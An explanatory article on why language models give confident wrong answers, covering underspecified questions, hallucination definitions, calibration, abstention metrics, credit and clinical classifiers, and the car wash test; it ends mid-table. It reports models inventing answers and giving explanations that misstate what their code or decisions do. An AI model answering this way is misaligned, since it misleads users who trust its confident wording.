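# Confident wrong answers from language models when the right answer depends on the situation

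## What the failure is and how it is measured

Large language models are computer programs that generate text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Many of the questions people ask these systems leave out something the answer depends on. In an invented example, someone receives an official letter refusing an application and asks, "How long do I have to appeal?" The deadline depends on the country, the type of decision and the date of the letter, none of which the user has mentioned. The model replies "30 days", which is right for some type of decision in some country. But this user might have only 14 days, ten of which have already passed, and nothing in the reply gives them a reason to check.

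A better reply would ask where the user lives and what decision depends on the letter. Users have difficulty noticing the difference. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) reports experiments in which people tended to overestimate the accuracy of model answers. Longer explanations increased their trust, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

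### Four errors that look alike to the user

The question "How long do I have to appeal?" is underspecified, meaning that its answer depends on a fact that neither the question nor the available context supplies. She, Liang and Kang (2026) point out in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* that the same request can be underspecified in one setting and complete in another. If the user had pasted the whole letter into the chat, the model might have had enough information to answer. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) separates underspecification from ambiguity, where a request has several readings. The appeal question has one reading, but its answer still depends on the missing fact.

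The error in "30 days" is that the model guessed the missing fact. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of over 35,000 unanswerable questions for testing models, includes an example where the stakes are clearer. A vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. A model that replies with a dose has assumed a weight without telling the owner what it is.

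Some questions rest on a false premise, meaning that they assume something untrue. If the law allows no appeal against the decision in the letter, a question about the appeal deadline has a false premise, and any deadline given in answer is wrong. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites earlier work in which even models with special training had difficulty identifying and refuting such premises. Underspecified questions and false premises both raise the issue of answerability, which is whether a question has a proper answer given the available information. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on declining to answer, treats answerability as a property of the question, separate from the model's confidence in a particular answer. A model may compute a high probability for "30 days" because appeal periods of that length are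 common in its training text, but that probability carries no information about where the user lives.

In a different kind of error, the question leaves out nothing the model needs, but the model follows a familiar cue and overlooks a condition that the question implies. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most language models, when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, recommend walking. They follow the cue of the short distance, although the car has to be there to be washed. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, since any model that can discuss car washes has the relevant fact. Hu, Tong and colleagues tested this explanation directly in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), using questions that required a choice between two similar scientists. Models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families often chose the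 wrong one, and in many of these cases the same model answered correctly when asked about the deciding facts separately.

A model can also answer more specifically than its knowledge allows. Granularity is how specific an answer is, such as whether it gives a day, a year or a decade, or a city or a country. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, give the example of Albert Einstein's date of birth. A model asked for it several times may give different days and months but always the year 1879. Any one full date could then easily be wrong, while "1879" is both correct and useful. Standard tests have mostly failed to detect this problem because they compare each answer with a reference at a single level of detail. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, proposed scoring against a range of correct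 answers, from specific to general.

In the remaining case, the model lacks the knowledge and answers anyway. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek "What does PGGB stand for?" and got three different expansions, all wrong. Some of what looks like missing knowledge is poor recall, however. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but fails to retrieve. Across 13 models, failure to retrieve was the main obstacle, and letting a model work through the question at length before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that it held but could not produce directly.

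Confident wrong answers are commonly called "hallucinations", but the term fits some of these four errors better than others. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements. An invented expansion of PGGB is the standard case, and a wrong birthday in the right year also qualifies. "Walk" is bad advice more than a false statement, but Hu and colleagues include it because they define hallucination as a mismatch between the answer that the prompt supports and the answer that frequent associations favour. The guessed deadline fits worst because it is correct for people in some country. It may even be correct for the user, but the model would have no better grounds for it in that case.

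Researchers have not agreed on a definition of hallucination either. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% of them defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. Kim and colleagues use the word only for confident errors, which they divide into two kinds by rewording the question. If some rewording produces the right answer, the knowledge was accessible and the model misapplied it. If none does, the knowledge is probably absent or inaccessible. The test is practical because about ten rewordings are enough for stable results. However, it requires a question with a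 known correct answer, so it cannot be used on the appeal question.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) also restricts the term "hallucination" to confident errors, so a wrong answer with a suitable warning doesn't count. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) broadens it to cover any inaccurate internal picture of the world that shows in a model's output. Two research groups that report hallucination rates may therefore be counting quite different things.

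### How a language model produces an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. "30 days" appears because those tokens are likely to follow a question about appeals.

The probabilities come from pretraining, in which developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next word well across huge amounts of text. As OpenAI notes, nobody has labelled the statements in that text as true or false, so the model learns only from examples of fluent language. A model's "knowledge" means the information that pretraining has left in these numbers.

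Developers then train the model further. Kirichenko and colleagues outline the usual sequence: the model imitates sample answers, then learns from human judgements about which answers are better, and more recently also trains on tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. This training turns a text predictor into an assistant, but much of the scoring gives more credit for a lucky guess than for admitting ignorance. Nothing in the basic procedure requires the model to check whether a question is answerable before it starts to answer.

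### Three meanings of confidence

"Confidence" can refer to the probability a model assigns to its answer, the certainty it states when asked, or the assurance its wording conveys. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can directly read the probability the model assigns to "A", "B", "C" or "D". For longer answers, they combine the probabilities of the individual tokens, or ask the question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. The model can state its certainty as a number or a phrase, such as "90% sure". The assurance of the wording depends largely on hedges such as "I think" or "might". Ordinary chatbot users usually see only the wording.

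Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on about 80% of the answers to which it attaches 80% confidence. Calibration can differ a good deal between kinds of confidence. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared them on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Computed probability was the best calibrated, followed by agreement among repeated answers, hedged wording and stated numbers. That ranking is provisional because *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that computed probability and stated certainty can change places depending on how researchers set up the comparison, even when the answers are identical.

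Wording is also difficult to interpret because readers disagree on what it means. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers to give a lower and an upper bound for how sure a model seemed of an answer. For English expressions, the average gap between the two bounds was 23 percentage points. Japanese speakers assigned lower values to strongly worded answers than speakers of the other six languages did.

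Even a well-calibrated model's confidence may not help identify its wrong answers. Yona, Geva and Matias describe a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. Researchers measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance, which is what the model with constant 60% confidence scores. AUROC can also measure how well a signal separates other pairs of groups, such as answerable and unanswerable questions.

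A model with a middling AUROC may have to withhold many correct answers to avoid most of its errors. Yona, Geva and Matias simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

### Counting answers, abstentions and errors

Abstention means declining to answer, either by saying "I don't know" or by asking a clarifying question, which requests the missing fact from the user. Kalai and colleagues count a request for more context as abstention. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) does too, provided the reply offers no candidate answer.

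The line between answering and abstaining is less clear than the definition suggests. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examines how research agents, which search for material over many steps before writing an answer, react to underspecified requests. In some runs the agent shows no awareness that anything is missing, in some it states an assumption and carries on, and in some it asks for clarification. Lack of awareness was the most common reaction in every agent. Runs that state an assumption are hard to score. "If you live in Germany, you have 30 days" is an answer under the rules of Sadi and colleagues, since it commits to a candidate. Kirichenko and colleagues might well count it as an abstention, because their definition of abstention includes caveats and partial answers.

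Two figures describe a system that may abstain. Coverage is the share of questions that it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions and gets 21 of the 70 wrong, its coverage is 70% and its selective risk is 21 divided by 70, or 30%. The measures come from older work on classifiers that can reject a doubtful case. Both are needed because, as Sadi and colleagues note, a model can reach a low selective risk by abstaining on everything hard. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares methods at the same coverage.

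Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini was right on 24% of the questions, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate, but it answered 99% of the questions (its coverage), and about 76% of those answers were wrong (its selective risk). The newer model answered 48% of the questions, and about 54% of those answers were wrong.

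High coverage is good only if the questions should be answered. A model that always answers will fail on the appeal question and the one about the dog. *AbstentionBench* therefore marks whether abstention is appropriate for each question, and reports how often a model abstains when it should. Most tests don't mark this, and many contain underspecified questions by accident. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) used a language model to look for questions whose meaning is unclear without more context, and found that they made up between 16% and more than 50% of the questions in widely used sets. When the researchers rewrote these questions to include the missing context and left the expected answers unchanged, the models' scores improved.

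## How conventional classifiers handle doubtful cases, and what changes with language models

Conventional classifiers are programs that give each case one of a fixed set of labels. Lenders use them to predict which applicants will fail to repay a loan. A classifier can use a simple rule to pass doubtful cases to a person, provided that its probabilities are accurate. They often aren't, and language models add other difficulties.

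### From a loan application to a decision

*CredWise* (2026) describes a typical system that starts from 18 fixed fields for each applicant. XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees, turns the fields into a raw probability of default. A fitted formula corrects that probability, and the system labels the applicant "default" if the result is at or above a cut-off of 0.23 and "non-default" if it is below. The system also reports a risk level, which is low below 0.15 and high from 0.30 upwards.

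Suppose an applicant's corrected probability of default is 0.38. The label is "default" and the risk level is high, although the applicant has a 0.62 probability of repaying. A low cut-off can still be sensible because, as *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025) points out, a missed default costs a lender far more than a false alarm. A cut-off of 0.23 gives the lowest expected cost if a missed default costs a little over three times as much as a false alarm.

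Classifiers built on neural networks usually get their probabilities from the softmax formula. The network computes a raw score z for each label, and softmax converts the n scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Here exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. If the raw score is 0.5 for "repay" and 0 for "default", the exponentials are 1.65 and 1, so the probability of "repay" is 1.65 divided by 2.65, or 0.62. The probabilities always add up to 1, so all of the probability goes to labels on the list, even when the case belongs to none of them. A language model uses the same formula to calculate its probabilities for the next token.

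A lender with an automated system may prefer to pass some applications to a person. C. K. Chow's reject rule, from 1970, specifies when to do so. Suppose that an error costs 1, a correct label costs nothing and a referral costs c. If the most likely label has probability p, using it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Referral costs less when 1 − p is greater than c, so the system should refer the case when p is below 1 − c. If p is 0.62 and c is 0.3, the threshold is 0.7 and the application goes to a person. If c were 0.4, the threshold would be 0.6 and the system would label the applicant itself.

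*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states that the rule is the best possible policy for any number of labels. That result assumes the system knows the true probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. However, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that the system only needs to know which side of the threshold a case falls on. With c at 0.2, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. But if a classifier reports 0.95 when the true probability is 0.6, the error moves the case across the threshold, and the classifier keeps a case it should refer.

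### Conventional classifiers can be confidently wrong too

The usual measure of such errors is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, which is the probability the classifier computes for its chosen label. They find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Suppose a classifier labels 60 applications with 90% confidence and gets 80% right, and labels 40 with 60% confidence and gets 65% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. ECE depends on where researchers draw the bins, so *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) recommends measures such as the Brier score for a broader assessment. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, and lower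 is better.

In 2017, neural networks were becoming more accurate but less well calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) traced this to the networks' size and training methods. It also found that temperature scaling, a very simple correction, was often the most effective. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. For example, raw scores of 4 and 1 give the leading label a probability of 95%, or 82% when T is 2. Developers choose T using data held out of training. The highest score stays highest, so accuracy does not change, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes. With two labels, the order of the cases by confidence doesn't change either, so temperature scaling improves calibration but leaves AUROC the same.

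Later findings on neural networks have been more mixed. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) reports that researchers judged the networks of 2017 to be poorly calibrated and those of 2021 to be well calibrated, and that both the type of network and the test data affected the result. In *Comparison of machine learning methods for prediction of venous thromboembolism* (2026), a deep neural network still overestimated the risk for high-risk patients and underestimated it for low-risk ones, while logistic regression and XGBoost were well calibrated. XGBoost sometimes needs correcting too. *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) reports that, on a German credit dataset, recalibration cut XGBoost's ECE by 76% but improved a random forest, another method based on decision trees, by less than 2%.

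All these corrections assume that new cases resemble the old ones. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel showed in 2017 that a network trained on handwritten digits could label random noise as a digit with about 91% confidence. They also found that confidence was usually lower on unfamiliar inputs and on errors than on correct answers, so low confidence still had some value as a warning. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that in a common type of network, confidence approaches 100% for almost any input that moves far enough from the training data. Far from that data, the raw scores change at a constant rate, so the gap between them keeps growing with distance, and softmax turns a large gap into near-certainty. Dividing the scores by a fixed temperature doesn't prevent this; the input just has to move further before confidence gets that high.

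More recent methods can return several labels when one would be unsafe. Conformal prediction uses past cases to build a set of labels that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) applied a version designed for incomplete records to XGBoost predictions of whether hospital patients would die. The method returned both labels, "death" and "survival", for 61% of patients in one database and 64% in another. Returning every possible label amounts to abstaining, so the extra safety left most patients without a useful answer.

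### What changes with free text

When an applicant skips the income box on a loan form, the lender's system has a blank in a known place, and developers have to decide how to handle it. One model in *Development and temporal validation of a calibrated machine learning model* predicts the results of blood tests for infection and has extra fields that record whether each value is missing. In *ClinicRealm*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) filled gaps for the conventional models with the patient's last recorded value. Neither method makes a classifier abstain. Staff can see and count the blanks, but a form reveals only the gaps that its designer foresaw. If the form has no field for an upcoming redundancy, an applicant who is about to lose their job gets the same score as an otherwise identical applicant who isn't.

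Free text has no empty field to show that information is missing. For example, "How long do I have to appeal?" omits the country without marking the omission. Researchers can create the same problem when they turn records into prose. In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6-Sol a short description of each cancer patient and asked for the probability of survival at 21 points over ten years. They left missing values out of the description instead of marking them as unknown, so a patient with no recorded cancer stage just had a slightly shorter description. They also tested removing whole categories of information. When they gave the model only treatment details, they still asked for a complete survival curve, and the average error for lung cancer patients in one dataset rose from 2.35 to 3.00 years.

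A lender's classifier has one task, which people choose before they train it, and they can choose badly. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes a widely used healthcare algorithm that predicted spending as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. A fixed target still gives auditors something definite to check, whereas a language model may have to work out its task from the wording of a request.

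Zhang and Coston tested this by asking 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for predictive systems. In the child-welfare version, staff needed to know a child's risk if they took no action. But staff had stepped in in some past cases, and their help may have made high-risk children look low-risk in the records. Under suitable assumptions, the solution is to train only on cases without intervention. When the prompt gave no hint of this, the six older models never solved the problem in child welfare or healthcare. The five newer models solved it in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. When the prompt specified the target, the assumption and the method, the rate was 99–100%. For the newer models, a plain description of how decisions affect outcomes was nearly always enough. The newer models could write the right code, but usually didn't recognise from the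 records alone that the task called for it.

The explanations were a poor guide to the code: in 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses without a hint, the explanation mentioned the effect of past decisions but the code did not account for it. Some of these responses stated this limitation. In one, GPT-6 Astra described its predictions as risk under past screening practices, which a careful reader could have acted on. Expert reviewers may not catch the problem in responses that don't state it. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment in which expert analysts followed their AI agent's randomly assigned preferences in 86% of choices about how to set up an analysis.

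Language models also lack the fixed labels that make a classifier's probability easy to interpret. A classifier assigns one probability to the label "default", but a chatbot can word the same claim in many ways. Suppose a model computes a probability of 0.40 for the reply "30 days", 0.15 for "Thirty days" and 0.10 for "You have 30 days". The claim then has a probability of at least 0.65. If the penalty for a referral is 0.4, Chow's threshold is 0.6, so the chatbot would refer the case if the rule were applied to the most likely wording, but answer if it were applied to the claim. The 0.65 is still only the probability that the model will make the claim, not that the claim is true for this user.

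Researchers can avoid the problem of wording by offering lettered options or asking for a number, but their choice affects the result. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) turned US Census records into questions and found that models gave materially different probabilities for the multiple-choice and chat-style versions. A stated number can also be unstable. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), language models forecast whether cancer drug trials would be completed. DeepSeek gave a probability of exactly 0 or 100% for 85% of the trials. When the researchers repeated the forecasts six times on a smaller set of trials, DeepSeek's answer switched between 0 and 100% for 21% of them.

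Most users of language models read an explanation instead of a number, and that explanation may be less informative about doubt than a score of 0.62. According to *TRIAGE* (2026), language models that predicted deaths in intensive care usually argued for one outcome instead of weighing the evidence for both. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes stated a decision rule that its predictions did not follow. Some methods try to avoid relying on the explanation by examining the model's internal states, but ordinary users have no access to them.

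### Both kinds of system on the same records

*Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* (Matsumoto, Ishihara and colleagues, 2026) compared a conventional model with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 175 patients with bleeding in the brain at a Japanese hospital. The models predicted which patients would die or leave hospital with at least moderate disability. The researchers trained the conventional model on 352 earlier patients, while the GPT models had no special training. All three received the same clinical measurements, but the conventional model used full brain scans and the GPT models used a few selected images.

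AUROC here measures how well the predictions separate patients with poor outcomes from the others. The scaled Brier score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the overall rate of poor outcomes for every patient. A negative score means the predictions are worse than using the overall rate for everyone.

| System | AUROC | Scaled Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional model | 0.85 | 0.23 |
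| GPT-4.1 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 with the conventional model's output in the prompt | 0.87 | 0.19 |

GPT-5 ranked the patients as well as the conventional model did, but its probabilities were too low. If doctors treated only the patients whose risk GPT-5 put at 50% or more, the balance of benefit and harm would be worse than if they treated everyone, because 79% of these patients had poor outcomes. Adding the conventional model's prediction to the prompt brought GPT-5's probabilities closer to the real outcomes but did not fully correct them. Matsumoto and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 partly anchored on the number it was given. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's scaled Brier score ran from −0.58 to 0.10. The researchers ran GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, after early tests showed little difference in accuracy.

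Zambrano Chaves and colleagues found a different pattern with a newer model, GPT-5.6-Sol. Its estimates of survival time were often nearly as accurate as those of random survival forests, a conventional method that the researchers trained separately for each cancer and dataset. For prostate cancer in one dataset, its average error was smaller, at 5.5 years against 6.6 for the forests. But GPT-5.6-Sol was worse at ranking patients by risk for every cancer in both datasets. In that prostate cancer group, it put 75% of comparable pairs of patients in the right order, against 82% for the forests. It was also less well calibrated in that dataset, where for all five cancers it failed a statistical test that the forests passed.

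Older and smaller language models did even worse. In *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 reached AUROCs of only 0.63 and 0.60 on two hospital prediction tasks, while a conventional model reached 0.85 and 0.89. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava, 2026) compared XGBoost with Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, at recognising acute kidney injury in 300 hospital admissions. Depending on the prompt, Qwen's accuracy ranged from 49% to 75%, but its average stated certainty stayed between 86% and 94%. On the 105 patients for whom XGBoost was most confident, it was right 99% of the time, while Qwen was right 65% of the time with an average stated certainty of 94%.

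Newer models are not typically this overconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured an ECE of about 0.07 for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5, compared with 0.17 for the older Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.05 for a human tester. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) reports 0.02 to 0.05 for a recalibrated credit model on real loan data, but the tasks are too different for an exact ranking.

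The conventional corrections can work on language models too. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) tested older models on 31 datasets and found a median ECE of 0.24 for GPT-4o-mini. On many datasets, the model's probabilities were consistently too high or consistently too low, an error that a fitted correction can remove. In the forecasts of cancer trials, a correction of the same type as the one in *CredWise* lowered DeepSeek's Brier score from 0.223 to 0.148. But fitting such a correction requires many answers to the same question with known outcomes. A bank can use thousands of past loans, while someone asking a chatbot about an appeal has only one question, whose outcome isn't known yet.

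### What conventional systems give up

The conventional approach works best when there is a well-defined table and plenty of past cases. Garnelo and Czarnecki gave Claude Opus 4.6 tables of numbers without letting it run code, and its accuracy fell as they added columns. With 16 or more columns, it did no better on most datasets than always choosing the most common label. The accuracy of eight conventional methods held steady or improved. The experiment mixed the original columns together at random, which removed their meaning. GPT-5 could rank stroke patients well from about 40 measurements, probably because those measurements kept meaningful names such as "creatinine" and "systolic blood pressure".

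The knowledge attached to those names helps when data are scarce. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* (Bigan and Dufour, 2026) found that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 did better on average than conventional methods with fewer than 50 training patients, and that this depended on telling the models what the data described. Language models can also use records that don't fit in a table. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, a conventional model did better than GPT-5 at identifying hospital deaths from structured records, with an AUROC of 0.94 against 0.81. In predicting deaths from notes written in the first 24 hours, DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.91 without special training, against 0.88 for the best of the smaller text models trained for the task.

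A conventional classifier can't take the appeal question until developers have chosen the input fields, listed the possible deadlines and collected past cases with known answers. The resulting form would show that the country was missing, but only because the developers had anticipated that it would matter. The classifier still couldn't answer a follow-up question about whether the appeal needs a lawyer. Kalai and colleagues have proved a link between errors in generated text and errors in classification, but a chatbot still has no form or fixed list of answers.

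A language model can take both questions, and when in doubt it can ask the user for the missing fact, which takes less effort than referring the case to an expert. If having to answer a clarifying question is 5% as bad for the user as getting a wrong deadline, then under Chow's rule the model should ask whenever its probability of being right is below 0.95. If the deadline varies between countries and the model has not been told the country, that probability would be far lower. Applying the rule requires an estimate of the probability that the answer is right, and the probability the model computes for the words "30 days" is not a substitute.

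## The car wash question: a familiar cue outweighs the purpose of the trip

A clarifying question helps only when the model lacks a fact, but models can also fail when the question gives them enough information. In February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chatbots, "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away," and asked whether to walk or drive. ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

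In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich describes a larger trial by Opper, a company that connects developers to many models through one service. Each of the 53 models had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. On a single run, 11 correctly chose "drive". Opper then asked every model ten more times, and only five were right all ten times: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and the older 2.0 Flash Lite). GPT-5 was right seven times. Another 33 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were never right. Ten runs are too few to prove that a model is reliable, since one that is right 90% of the time would still get all ten right in about a third of such tests.

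The reasons given for walking were mostly sensible for short trips: walking 50 metres is quick, saves fuel and is better for the environment. Some models came close to the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, although the car was at home. Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" in the single run, but its only reason was that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the ten later runs, it gave the same argument but chose "walk" every time.

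Opper also had the polling company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% of them chose "drive". Only seven of the 53 models did better over ten runs. The people chose between two buttons and had little reason to think hard, so they would probably do better with more care, but the result still shows that the question is easy to get wrong in a hurry.

### Is the question itself unclear?

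Some defenders of the models blamed the question. One, quoted in IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, called it a "stupid and unclear example". This criticism has some merit. *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) writes the problem out as explicit rules, and "drive" follows only if we also assume that the car is with its owner and not already at the car wash, which the user never says.

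People routinely leave such facts out. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of advice to people in difficult circumstances, cites the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give only as much information as the listener needs. Here the wording also implies the missing fact, because someone who asks whether to drive to the car wash presumably has a car to drive, and the only car in the question is the dirty one. The question is therefore not underspecified in the way the appeal question is.

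The models' behaviour also counts against the objection. If they had assumed that the car was already at the car wash, their reasons should have mentioned it, but they wrote about distance and fuel. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) supplied the missing fact by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 a profile of a user who was at home, with a Honda Civic parked in the driveway. The model still recommended walking in 14 of 20 runs, compared with all 20 without the profile. The extra information helped a little, but its absence can't have been the main problem.

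IBM's researchers doubted that models should ask users what they mean. Chris Hay said that constant questions "would get annoying really quickly", and Marina Danilevsky pointed out that people also get angry when a model jumps to conclusions. Models couldn't ask questions in Opper's test. It would take a different kind of test to find out whether they ask when a fact really is missing.

### How a short distance wins

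*The Model Says Walk* examines how the distance and the purpose of the trip combine to produce an answer. Li and colleagues used seven open models from the Qwen and GPT-OSS families, because researchers can read their probabilities directly. They gave each model the question, added the word "Final:" so that the answer had to come next, and compared the probabilities of two words:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

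This score, called the log-odds, is positive when "walk" is more likely than "drive", negative when it is less likely, and 0 when the two are equally likely. With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models gave "walk" the higher probability in all six wordings the researchers tried. Their average scores ran from 2.2 to 13.8, so "walk" was between nine times and about a million times as likely as "drive". Only GPT-OSS-120B gave "drive" the higher probability, with an average score of −2.4.

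Li and colleagues then varied the distance in 14 steps, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. As a control, they asked about a trip to a coffee shop at the same distances. It makes sense to walk to a nearby coffee shop and drive to a distant one, but getting the car washed requires driving at any distance. If the need for the car controlled the decision, the car wash score would have the same negative value at every distance.

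No model produced a flat line. In all seven, the car wash score fell with distance along much the same S-shaped curve as the coffee score, only lower. The purpose of the trip acted like a roughly constant deduction:

car wash score ≈ coffee shop score + δ, where δ is negative

| Model | Coffee shop at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | Average shift δ | Nearest tested car wash for which it favours driving |
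|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B have almost the same deduction for the purpose of the trip, but only GPT-OSS-120B answers correctly at short distances. Its preference for walking is so weak, even for coffee 10 metres away, that a small deduction is enough. Qwen3-4B has the largest deduction of the seven models, but its preference for walking is larger still. The purpose of the trip moved Qwen3-4B's score four times as far as GPT-OSS-120B's, although the answers alone would suggest that GPT-OSS-120B understood the errand and Qwen3-4B ignored it.

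A sloping line can be reasonable, because the car has to be at the car wash however near it is, and 100 kilometres is also too far to walk. A model could therefore favour driving more strongly at that distance than at 10 metres. The stronger evidence of a mistake is that six models switch from walking to driving, at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, when distance should not affect the choice at all. The scores also measure only which answer a model favours before it writes any reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B passed the scored test but was right in only one of ten runs in Opper's test, where it had to explain its choice.

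The purpose of the trip can outweigh the familiar cue when the deduction is large enough. Li and colleagues also varied how far someone has to take a large purchase home, and four of six models chose the workable option at every distance. To find out where models fail most, the researchers wrote 500 everyday prompts, called the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), and tested 14 models on them. Where a hidden constraint applied, the models were right 84% of the time on average. They did worst, at 62%, when something had to be present at the destination, as the car does at a car wash. For other constraints, such as a shop that doesn't offer the service or a job that is too heavy to do by hand, the averages were between 82% and 93%. In scenarios with three versions, accuracy rose from 70% to 84% as the misleading cue became weaker.

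### Asking again with the constraint removed

The right answer to these HOB prompts is always the cautious one that allows for the constraint. A model that recommended driving out of habit would therefore do well on walk-or-drive questions, even if its answers didn't depend on why the car was needed. To test for this, Li and colleagues changed the errand to buying a gift card at the car wash, which doesn't require the car. A model that responds to the purpose of the trip will change its answer to walking, while one that has learned "drive" as the safe reply will still recommend driving.

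HOB includes such rewrites, but they often change the length and wording as well as the constraint. Li and colleagues built CORE-100 to avoid this. It contains 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by a small edit, such as replacing a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. At least four of five human raters had to agree on the better action in each version. Ten models each answered every version seven times, choosing between two options.

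The researchers score the pairs by selectivity:

S = pA − pR

Here pA is the probability that the model chooses the cautious action when the constraint is active, and pR is the same probability when the researchers have removed the constraint. A perfect model scores 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always chooses the cautious action scores 1 − 1 = 0, even though it gets every question with an active constraint right.

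S is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61 for GPT-5.4. The human raters scored 0.867, which is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to select the scenarios. In the table, "presence questions" are those where something has to be at the destination. Li and colleagues calculated S before rounding.

| | pA | pR | S | pA on presence questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
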